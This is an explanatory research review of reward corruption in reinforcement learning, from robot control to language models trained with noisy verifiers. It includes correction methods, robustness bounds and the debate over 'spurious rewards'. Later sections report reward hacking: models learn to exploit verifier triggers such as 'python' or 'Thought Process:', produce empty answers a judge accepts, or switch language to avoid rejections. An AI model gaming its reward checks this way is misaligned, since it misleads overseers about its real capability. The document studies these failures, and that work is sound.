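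One of these learners maximises the observed reward. If a corrupt state shows the highest reward but has the lowest true reward, this learner goes there and stays. The other learner allows for corruption by treating each observed reward as evidence and maximising the true reward it expects. But it can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a false reading. For almost any initial beliefs, it ends up preferring one state, and another environment could produce the same observations while giving that state the minimum true reward and a different state the highest. Allowing for corruption therefore does not help if the learner has no way to locate it.

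This worst-case result does not imply that two faulty states will usually ruin a policy. If a fault replaced the rewards in two of 100 states with ordinary values, a learner would probably prefer one of the other 98. The boat and the shower are worse because the fault produces a very high reward, so training selects the faulty state. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed and true rewards never differ by more than a small amount ε. A learner that maximises the observed reward would then lose at most 2ε per step, because it could overrate its own choice by ε and underrate the best one by ε. They rejected the assumption because all of their examples violate it.

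PPO, SAC and TD3 resemble the learner that maximises observed reward, except that they do not visit every state. A policy that explores poorly may never find the faulty range of the walker's sensor, in which case the fault will not affect its true return. More thorough exploration or longer training makes finding it more likely. The absence of problems early in training is therefore weak evidence that the reward is correct, and a sudden rise in the received reward may mean that the policy has found an error in it.

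## Can a learner be protected against corrupted rewards?

Everitt and colleagues proved that no learner can cope with every possible corruption of its rewards, so any method of protection has to assume something about the errors. It may assume that the errors occur at a known rate, affect only a few episodes, or make the learner's predictions erratic, or that the right reward arrives more often than any wrong one. How well a method works depends largely on how closely its assumption matches the actual errors.

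### Correcting for a known error rate

Suppose a detector reports 1 for success and 0 for failure. It misreports a success with probability e₁ and a failure with probability e₀. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each report with a different number, x₁ for a reported success and x₀ for a reported failure, chosen so that the average is right in both cases:

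(1 − e₁) x₁ + e₁ x₀ = 1

e₀ x₁ + (1 − e₀) x₀ = 0

The solution is

x₁ = (1 − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

x₀ = −e₀ / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

With e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.2, a reported success counts as 1.286 and a reported failure as −0.143. A true success then earns 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average, and a true failure earns 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

This removes the incentive that kept the robot in the earlier example away from its goal, when false 1s rewarded it for every step it spent elsewhere. But the assumed error rates have to be accurate. If both true error rates are 0.2 and the designer assumes 0.19, each step away from the goal still gives an average reward of 0.016. At γ = 0.99, staying away forever is then worth 1.6 points, while finishing now is worth only 0.98.

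The corrected reward also becomes noisier as the error rate approaches one half. When both error rates equal e, its variance for a given true reward is e(1 − e)/(1 − 2e)².

| Error rate e | Reported success counts as | Reported failure counts as | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 24.8 |
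| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 625 |

For a 0-or-1 reward, the correction only subtracts e₀ and divides the result by 1 − e₀ − e₁. This multiplies the noise and the gap between success and failure by the same factor, so the learner needs as much data as it would without the correction. If every episode has the same length, the correction should make little difference to PPO, which is largely unaffected by the scale of rewards.

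For rewards with more than two values, Wang and colleagues use a *confusion matrix* C, which gives the probability of observing each value for each true value. The corrected rewards are C⁻¹R, where R lists the possible values. Continuous rewards must first be sorted into intervals. If C is known and invertible, a table-based learner still converges to the best policy, but the upper bound on the data it needs grows by a factor of 1/det(C)².

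Wang and colleagues tested PPO on five Atari games, with three training runs per setting. The table shows scores with noisy rewards before the arrow and scores with rewards corrected using the true error rates after it.

| Game | Noise rate 0.1 | Noise rate 0.3 | Noise rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1835 → 1737 | 538 → 1669 | 495 → 1806 |
| Carnival | 1239 → 3967 | 920 → 4220 | 380 → 4089 |
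| Phoenix | 4609 → 7586 | 2600 → 4172 | 127 → 4970 |
| MsPacman | 1709 → 2547 | 1110 → 1470 | 492 → 1448 |
| Seaquest | 849 → 1611 | 409 → 728 | 0 → 493 |

The correction raised 14 of the 15 scores. The gains at 0.7 are less impressive than they look, because once the learner knows to reverse it, a binary reward that is wrong 70% of the time carries as much information as one that is wrong 30% of the time. The corrected scores at the two rates are similar.

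Usually nobody knows the error rates. Wang and colleagues estimate them by collecting repeated rewards for the same state and action, treating the most common value as the true reward, and counting how often the rewards differ from it. This requires the true reward to be deterministic, because otherwise the learner can't separate real variation from errors. It also requires states to recur, which they almost never do in the Atari games, so the program treats neighbouring frames as the same state. At a noise rate of 0.3, PPO's average improvement was 81% with estimated rates, compared with 120% with the true rates, and on Seaquest the score fell from 409 to 262.

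Researchers have since applied the same correction to language models and computer-use agents. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) builds it into PPO, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports gains of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics. However, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no consistent gain at 50% noise, even when the correction used the true noise rates.

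### Replacing the reward with a prediction

*Reward estimation* trains a network to predict the reward from the state, the action and the next state, then gives the learner the prediction instead of the received reward. If a walker has received about 4 points in a hundred similar situations, a sudden 40 is probably wrong, but a correction based only on the received reward can't use that history. The network averages out random errors but keeps any bias. The method therefore depends on the average received reward being the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

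Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, predict a distribution of rewards instead of an average. Their network divides the range of rewards into intervals, estimates the probability of each, and moves the received reward into the most likely one. Suppose an action truly earns 2 points, but 40% of the time the learner receives 10. The average is 5.2, so reward estimation would rank this action above one that reliably earns 4. The most common value is still 2, so the distributional method ranks the two actions correctly. It assumes only that the true interval is the most common one.

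Chen and colleagues trained PPO for 2 million steps with 50 seeds per setting. The corruption moved a fixed share of rewards into other intervals at random. The table shows true returns with ten intervals and half of the rewards corrupted. In Reacher, an arm reaches for a target, and all returns are negative.

| Task | PPO, clean rewards | PPO | Reward estimation | True-rate correction | Distributional critic |
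|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2123 | 2188 | 2104 | 2632 | 2664 |
| HalfCheetah | 2621 | 948 | 1166 | 763 | 2259 |
| Walker2D | 2222 | 1464 | 1727 | 884 | 2170 |
| Reacher | −4.9 | −42.4 | −77.8 | −19.0 | −20.5 |

The distributional critic in the last column received no information about the corruption and estimated the number of intervals itself. On HalfCheetah it kept 84% of its clean return, while plain PPO kept 36%. Correction with the true confusion matrix did worse than no protection on HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Chen and colleagues suggest that this correction does poorly because it ignores the state and depends on a scaling setting that nobody can tune without seeing the true rewards.

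Hopper is a poor test of protection at this level because PPO did no worse with corrupted rewards than with clean ones, and it scored higher, at about 2,700, when a tenth of the rewards were corrupted. The standard errors of the corrupted runs are below 100 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues think mild noise helps PPO explore on this task, which makes Hopper a better example of helpful reward noise than the small samples discussed earlier.

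The distributional critic assumes that the true interval receives more rewards than any other, and it performs poorly when this is false. With 70% of rewards corrupted, its return on HalfCheetah was 2,054 with 16 intervals but only 540 with six. In both cases the true interval receives 30% of the rewards. With 16 intervals the other 70% is spread thinly, but with six, a single wrong interval can easily receive more than 30%.

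The protection reduced performance on clean rewards only slightly. The largest loss on the three walking and running robots was 4%, on Walker2D, which is within the usual variation between runs. The size of the loss depends on how the critic estimates the range of rewards, which it does from the last 20 rounds of training. When Chen and colleagues used the whole history instead, the clean return on HalfCheetah fell from 2,698 to 1,668, because the many low rewards from early training kept the estimated maximum too low for the improving policy. Training also took 34 minutes per run instead of 26.

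Chen and colleagues did not test SAC or TD3. The closest test used DDPG, which TD3 extends, to balance a pendulum. With 70% of rewards corrupted, the distributional critic improved the return from −323 to −178. With 90% corrupted, it improved the return from −786 to −600, while correction with the true matrix lowered it to −1,192.

### Filtering out unusual data

Another approach, from robust statistics, lets the corruption take any form but limits how much of the data it can affect. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) allow an adversary to change every reward and transition in a fraction ε of the training episodes. They prove that no algorithm can always come closer than ε/(2(1 − γ)) to the best possible value. For rewards between 0 and 1, that gap is half a percent of the maximum value when ε is 1%.

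The guarantees for actual algorithms are weaker. Natural policy gradient, an ancestor of PPO, is guaranteed to lose at most order √ε if the false rewards stay within the normal range. For false rewards of unlimited size, Zhang, Chen and colleagues add a filter and prove a loss of at most order ε^(1/4). Halving this bound requires one-sixteenth as many corrupted episodes. The proofs assume that Q is a linear function of known features, there are few possible actions, and training starts from a good variety of states.

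The filter works on the regression that turns the data into a policy update. It measures how strongly each data point pulls on the fitted line and finds the direction in which these pulls vary most. It then removes points with an extreme pull in that direction, fits the line again, and repeats until the remaining pulls are similar.

The filter was tested on six simulated robots with TRPO, PPO's immediate predecessor, using three seeds. Corrupting 1% of the episodes with very large false rewards made ordinary TRPO fail on all six, and in one demonstration HalfCheetah learned to run backwards. With the filter, TRPO performed about as well as it did on clean data. When there was no corruption, the filter did not visibly reduce performance. It detected large false rewards, which were the most harmful, more reliably than small ones. On Humanoid, ordinary TRPO learned normally when the false rewards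 were small.

All six tasks reward the robot at nearly every step. In tasks where success is rare, the first genuine success will also look like an outlier, and a filter might remove the most useful data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list extending the method to PPO and SAC as an open problem. The filter also becomes slow and uses a lot of memory with large networks.

A learner can also limit the influence of extreme data without removing any. The *Huber loss* counts small errors by half their square and large ones roughly in proportion to their size. With its threshold set to 1, an error of 10 counts as 9.5, compared with 50 under half the squared error. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) added this loss to the offline method IQL. It helped mainly against false transitions, which produced extreme targets for the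 critic, whereas false rewards barely changed the distribution of those targets.

Even without added protection, IQL largely kept its performance when random errors corrupted the rewards in 30% of the recorded steps, while two other offline methods, EDAC and MSG, lost much of theirs. Yang, Zhong and colleagues attribute this to how IQL learns its policy. It imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a higher estimated advantage, so a false reward can change the weights but does not push the policy towards actions absent from the data. Plain imitation, which ignores reward, lost just 0.4% on average across all kinds of corruption, but it can't improve much on the behaviour it copies. The researchers also prove that corruption adds an error of order √(ζ/N) to IQL, where ζ is the total corruption and N the number of recorded steps. If the corrupted share stays at 30%, this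 error does not shrink with more data.

Recent offline work provides less evidence about corrupted rewards. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) improved IQL and its robust version by favouring solutions that tolerate small changes to the network's weights, and *ADG* (2025) repairs corrupted recordings with a diffusion model. Both papers' main experiments corrupt observations alone or several parts of the data together, so they do not show how much either method helps against false rewards alone. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds calibrated noise during training to limit the influence of any one step or trajectory, so that a policy can be certified against a limited number of altered records.

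### Slowing down when predictions become erratic

Corrupted rewards can make the critic's prediction errors, δ, vary more. Zhang, Ma and colleagues use this as a warning sign in their 2026 method. After each batch, the method compares the variance of δ with its running average. A trust score between 0 and 1 rises by 0.02 if the variance is below the average and falls by 0.05 if it is above. The score scales PPO's learning rate.

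This assumes that corruption comes in bouts with calm periods between them. The trust score holds steady only if the variance is below its running average in about 71% of batches (0.05/0.07). Under constant noise, the variance should be above its average about as often as below it, so the score would drift towards zero and learning would slow, even though later data would be no better.

The results on HalfCheetah are consistent with this concern. In one comparison where errors affected a constant half of the rewards, the mean return was 89 with the method and 127 without it. When the share of affected rewards rose from 20% to 60% during training, the mean return was 21 with the method and 19 without it, and one of five runs failed with the method, compared with two of five without it.

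In the main comparison, under constant noise, the method had a mean return of 62, against 30 for a version of PPO that adjusts its learning rate differently. The standard deviations across the five seeds were 105 and 57, and the method's worst run was lower (−26 against −7). The reported halving of the failure rate is again a difference of one run. All of these returns are very low for HalfCheetah, which may be due as much to the short training as to the noise.

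Letting the trust score recover seems to matter. A version in which it could only fall had a mean return of −44, with one run at −242.

Other methods change the learning update. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) tested one such method with noisy rewards on HalfCheetah and Pusher. The new method was stable on both tasks, while a modified SAC was the most robust on HalfCheetah but did badly on Pusher.

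*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method had smoother prediction errors than SAC under noisy rewards and takes this as a sign of robustness. However, smooth errors only show that the critic's predictions fit the rewards it receives, and those rewards may be wrong.

### How much corruption can any learner absorb?

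A separate body of theory bounds the total corruption. In each of T episodes, the corruption can change the expected return by at most some amount, and C is the sum of these amounts. The aim is to prove that regret, here the true return lost over all T episodes, grows slowly with both T and C.

In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) gave the first such result for episodes in which both rewards and transitions may be corrupted. They explain that corruption is especially harmful at the start, because many learners try every action early on and then rarely return to those that did badly. A few false rewards can therefore make them abandon the best action almost permanently. Their method runs several learners in parallel, and the slower, more cautious ones correct the mistakes of the faster ones.

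In their bound, C multiplies √T. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduced this to a sum, √T + C, for tasks with finitely many states and actions. Their learner doesn't need C as an input, because it runs versions that assume different amounts of corruption and compares their results. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) notes that a matching lower bound exists, so no algorithm can do much better in general.

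The difference is large. The table shows it for T = 10,000 and C = 50, with returns between 0 and 1, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Result | Setting | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Finite states | (1 + C)√T + C² | 7,600 |
| Wei and colleagues | Linear, practical to compute | √((1 + C)T) | 714 |
| Wei and colleagues | Finite states | √T + C | 150 |

A learner that earned nothing would lose at most 10,000, so the top bound guarantees little. The bottom bound limits the loss to 0.015 per episode. But if corruption affects a constant 5% of episodes, C grows in proportion to T, and the bound on the loss per episode never falls below about 0.05.

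Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, proved a bound of the same additive form for nonlinear functions when C is known. Their learner gives less weight to data from unfamiliar situations, where a false reward may be the only evidence about an action. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, address a similar weakness in learners that divide each reward by the action's probability, so that a false reward of 1 for an action with a probability of 1% counts as 100. Their algorithm achieves the best possible dependence on C, up to logarithmic factors, even when the adversary sees the action before corrupting the reward, but only for one-step problems with linear rewards.

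None of these bounds applies directly to PPO, SAC or TD3 with deep networks. The finite-state bounds contain the number of states as a hidden factor. Dividing each of the walker's 17 observations into ten levels would give 10¹⁷ states, which would make the guarantee meaningless. Ye and colleagues replace the number of states with the *eluder dimension*, roughly the number of times a learner's prediction can be wrong in a new situation after fitting all the earlier ones. This number is small for linear functions, but nobody has shown that it is for the networks used in robotics. Their proof also requires an exact solution to a weighted regression, which gradient training of a deep network doesn't guarantee. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) comes closer to PPO because its algorithm improves a policy directly, but its result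 for corrupted rewards covers only finite states and a learner that sees the reward of every action, including those it did not take.

*Reward poisoning* is deliberate corruption of the rewards. The same budget applies, and the effect to measure is how far the learned policy moves from the intended one. How much corruption an attacker needs depends on the task as well as the learner. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) identifies which tasks with a linear structure are vulnerable to a limited budget and which are intrinsically robust. If learners in two experiments differ in how well they resist poisoning, the tasks may therefore be the reason, even if the algorithms also differ.

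### Errors that look like ordinary rewards

All of these protections fail for the walker with the faulty speed sensor, which receives 6.5 points per step instead of 1.5 when it leans forward. A correction based on error rates can't distinguish this from a true 6.5 earned by running upright. A majority vote over repeated visits returns 6.5, and so does a reward network, because posture is among its inputs. Once most of the data come from leaning, a filter has no basis for removing them and might remove the upright steps instead. The prediction errors stabilize as the critic adapts to the 6.5 reward, so a method that slows learning during unstable periods would let learning continue at full speed. The sensor is faulty in every episode, so in the budget theory C grows in proportion to T.

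Detecting this fault requires information from outside the reward signal. For example, the designers could estimate speed from the robot's joint angles and foot contacts. This estimate would differ from the sensor's reading only when the robot leans, so the designers could tell which rewards to distrust.

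## How does reward noise affect language models trained by reinforcement learning?

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics and programming. A program or a second model checks each answer and supplies the reward, and these checkers make mistakes. In 2025, two groups reported that some models still improved greatly when 40% of the rewards were wrong, or even when all were random. Critics have since questioned what the models learned and how the experiments measured it.

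### Rewards for whole answers

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. Robot policies usually start untrained, but a *base model* has already learned to predict text by studying a huge collection of documents, so it can often solve some of the problems it will be trained on before reinforcement learning begins.

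During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and a *verifier* gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The verifier may compare the final answer with an answer key or run a program against a set of tests, or it may be another language model. For open-ended questions, a *reward model* trained on human preferences gives a score instead. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a correct answer that it rejects.

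PPO can train on these rewards, but most recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but has no critic. It compares each answer with the others to the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

This *group-normalised advantage* applies to every token in answer i and replaces PPO's advantage in the update. If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

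### One wrong score in a group of eight

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. The table shows the advantages when the verifier makes no mistakes, when it accepts one wrong answer, and when it rejects one correct answer.

| Answer | No mistakes | One false positive | One false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, scored 1 | +1.73 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, scored 0 | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |
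| The misjudged answer | – | +1.29 | −0.38 |

One mistaken reward changes all eight advantages because it changes the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. The advantages of the two correct answers add up to 3.46 without mistakes, 2.58 with the false positive and 2.27 with the false negative. The update still favours correct answers overall, but less strongly.

A false positive does more harm when all eight answers to a question are wrong. If the verifier made no mistakes, the model would learn nothing from that group of answers. With one false positive, the accepted wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers at random, 57% of such groups contain at least one false positive.

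Flipping all eight scores reverses the sign of every advantage when the group contains both correct and wrong answers. If all eight answers are wrong, the flip makes them all accepted, and the model still learns nothing from the group.

### Flipping 40% of the rewards

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 57,000 mathematics problems. They flipped the rewards for every answer to a randomly chosen share of the problems, then measured the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

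Accuracy rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions. Training failed at 50%, where the reward carries no information. Learning at 40% was to be expected because, by the flip formula, correct answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. But the model lost surprisingly little accuracy, given that the gap between those averages was only a fifth of its normal size.

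The low starting score exaggerates this tolerance. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement learning, using a different prompt. Much of the rise from 5% therefore probably came from the model learning to present answers in a form the checker could read. The flips reduced the improvement by about 5% if the starting score is taken as 5%, but by about 11% if it is taken as 41.6%.

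The tolerance also depended on the base model. Qwen2.5-3B still learned with 40% flips, but more slowly, while the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero at 30%.

Lv and colleagues then stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the use of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to". Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the model's reasoning grew so long that it hit the length limit before giving an answer. Lv and colleagues conclude that the training mostly brings out abilities the model acquired earlier.

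Training on open-ended questions was less tolerant of reward noise. In head-to-head comparisons, a language model trained with an 85% accurate reward model had only a 4-point advantage over one trained with a 75% accurate reward model, but a 25-point advantage over one trained with a 65% accurate reward model. The least accurate reward model's scores also varied much less between answers, so accuracy may not be the only reason for the difference.

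Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected flips of individual answers only to slow learning. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which used GRPO on programming tasks, instead found individual flips more harmful, according to the summary in *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of clean training, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The eight-answer example suggests that this is because individual flips, unlike whole-group flips, create false advantages in groups that should provide no learning signal.

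### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues went further and removed all information from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics, for 300 steps of GRPO with 16 answers per question. Its MATH-500 accuracy was 49.4% before training. The table shows the gain from each reward.

| An answer earns 1 point if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
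| it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a wrong answer that is common in the untrained model | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a boxed expression | 13.8 |

Reward probabilities of 0.1%, 30%, 50% and 70% all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, although the speed of improvement varied. There was no change when the probability was zero.

When rewards are assigned by coin toss and then normalised, answers with negative advantages are correct just as often as those with positive ones. The fact that a model's correct answers are often rewarded therefore can't explain why random rewards help.

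The gains did not carry over to most other models. OLMo2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse with random ones. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and also found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The effect on this Qwen model is therefore reproducible, but its cause is disputed.

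### Three explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Training strengthens useful habits of the base model | Only models with such habits gain, and a prompt that triggers the habit also helps |
| Clipping turns random rewards into a push towards common behaviour | The gain disappears without clipping |
| The base model has memorised the test questions | The gain disappears on new questions |

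Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a distinctive habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers. About 61% of the answers with code were correct, compared with roughly a third of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

If this habit causes the gain, triggering it without training should also help. Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points, compared with 21 from training on random rewards. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before when Shao and colleagues rewarded common wrong answers only if they contained no Python.

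Random rewards don't depend on whether the model writes code or on anything else it does, and the average advantage is zero, so without clipping the average update is zero. Clipping breaks this balance because its limit is one-sided. For example, suppose a token has a probability of 2% and ε = 0.2. Once earlier updates on the same batch have raised the probability above 2.4%, a positive advantage can't raise it further, but a negative one can still lower it. Random rewards therefore tend to bring the token's probability back down.

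For a token with a probability of 85%, the upper clipping limit would be 102%, which is above the maximum of 100%, so clipping never restricts its increase. If its probability drops below 68%, clipping pushes it back up. Common tokens can therefore gain probability more easily than rare ones, and the model does more of what it already did, which helps only if its usual behaviour is good.

Shao and colleagues tested this by training with clipping disabled. Random rewards then gave no reliable improvement, but some runs still reached high accuracy, depending on the seed, so an individual run can improve without clipping.

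Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed a single problem exactly. These results are strong evidence that the problems in MATH-500, and probably many of their solutions, were in Qwen's earlier training data.

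Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these, random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed its performance. This supports the memorisation explanation, but the experiment also replaced competition problems with long calculations, and its correct reward gave partial credit for answers close to the right value. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with these calculations, even if no question had leaked.

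A better comparison uses problems of the same type. On the 2024 edition of the American competition AIME, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, written after the model's training data was collected, all the rewards except the one for correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. Each edition has just 30 problems, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the smaller gains on the 2025 edition support memorisation as the explanation.

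The three explanations are compatible. A memorised solution is also a highly probable sequence of tokens, so clipping could strengthen it in the same way as a habit of writing code.

### The rebuttals of 2026

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the explanation based on clipping in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, a paper revised in January 2026. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping under random rewards and conclude that this effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. In their account, clipping mainly makes the model's outputs less varied, which alone does not make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, including *distilled* ones, which were trained on another model's answers, and attribute the gains to the strength of the base model.

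Those results show that the effect isn't unique to Qwen2.5-Math, but they are weaker evidence against memorisation because the experiments again rely mainly on MATH-500, and a distilled model could have learned test problems from the answers it was trained on. Chen, Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes reduced accuracy.

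*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the model and traces the gains in Qwen2.5 to particular layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. The analysis counts every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes part of its conclusion, because a model could also start answering a question correctly for other reasons.

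Part of the gain may come from how researchers measured the starting point. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen base models score much lower when the question is wrapped in the official chat format. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only brought it up to the score it could already reach without that format, although random rewards still raised the score somewhat further. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that training should at least beat the score the model reaches before this training when the prompt includes a few worked examples.

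Shao and colleagues have since moved closer to their critics' view. The original version of their paper left the exact mechanism for future work, but the revised abstract of February 2026 gives clipping as the explanation. They now also warn that random rewards can give Qwen large gains "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Bridgewater's *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026) disputes the claim that a model trained on "100% incorrect" answers does only about 5% worse than one trained on clean data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found one way such a claim can be wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in its noisy data were correct, because the original answer key was incomplete or the checker failed to recognise an equivalent answer. Training entirely on wrong answers lowered MATH-500 accuracy by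 9.0 points compared with clean training. The average loss over five benchmarks rose from 1.5 points at 10% noise to 9.8 at 100%.

These wrong answers came from the model's own common mistakes, so they do more damage than random flips because they consistently reward the same errors. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Lv and colleagues, whose flips did not depend on what the model wrote.

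### False positives and false negatives

As before, e₀ is the rate of false positives and e₁ the rate of false negatives. If both errors are random, correct answers earn more than wrong ones by an average of

J = 1 − e₀ − e₁

The constant in the flip formula, which could keep a robot away from its goal, cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a simplified version of GRPO and predicted that learning should slow as J shrinks towards zero, have no consistent direction at J = 0, and reverse when J is negative.

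They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems with groups of eight answers, and averaged the results for each setting over five runs. The results agreed with the prediction, but false positives did more harm than false negatives. At J = 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems on its first attempt when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. With a perfect verifier, it solved 20.8%.

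One reason for the difference is that GRPO normalises rewards by dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose a quarter of the answers to a question are correct, and J is 0.8. If all the errors are false positives, 40% of answers earn a reward, with a standard deviation of 0.49. If all are false negatives, 20% do, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The signal is therefore about 18% weaker with false positives than with false negatives. On easy questions, where most answers are correct, false negatives weaken it more.

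Real verifiers differ in which errors they make. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones (J ≈ 0.90), while a language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones (J ≈ 0.50). False negatives can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, correcting a rule-based checker's false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%.

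### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

J does not identify the most dangerous false positives, which depend on something the model can write. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean rewards. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much more reward answers with the trigger received than other answers.

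Training can also fail when nobody has deliberately corrupted the verifier. One language-model judge tended to approve answers that opened with a phrase typical of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94.26% of its outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers that the judge accepted.

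Like the false readings of the walker's speed sensor, these errors may be rare at first, but training makes them common. GRPO can also make recovery difficult. Once every answer in a group triggers the error, they all receive a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward-based update to the model.

Some systematic errors do not lead to collapse. The tests for one set of Python problems accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on other problems barely changed. The false positives did not become more frequent over 800 training steps, apparently because the model had no simple way to produce them reliably. Models can also learn to avoid systematic false negatives. When a checker rejected answers in English, one model began to answer in Chinese.

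### Algorithm, base model or benchmark?

Tolerance of random reward noise depends most clearly on the base model. With the same PPO procedure, Qwen2.5-7B learned well with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B failed at 30%. With the same GRPO procedure, random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not OLMo2. Llama and OLMo2 were both weaker at mathematics before this training, so the difference may come from the base model's skill, its habits or its memorization of the test.

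The apparent tolerance of reward noise also depends on the benchmark. Gains are smaller on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024 with the same model, algorithm and rewards, so the algorithm cannot explain the difference. MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen models in particular, because higher accuracy may only mean that the model has become better at recalling solutions.

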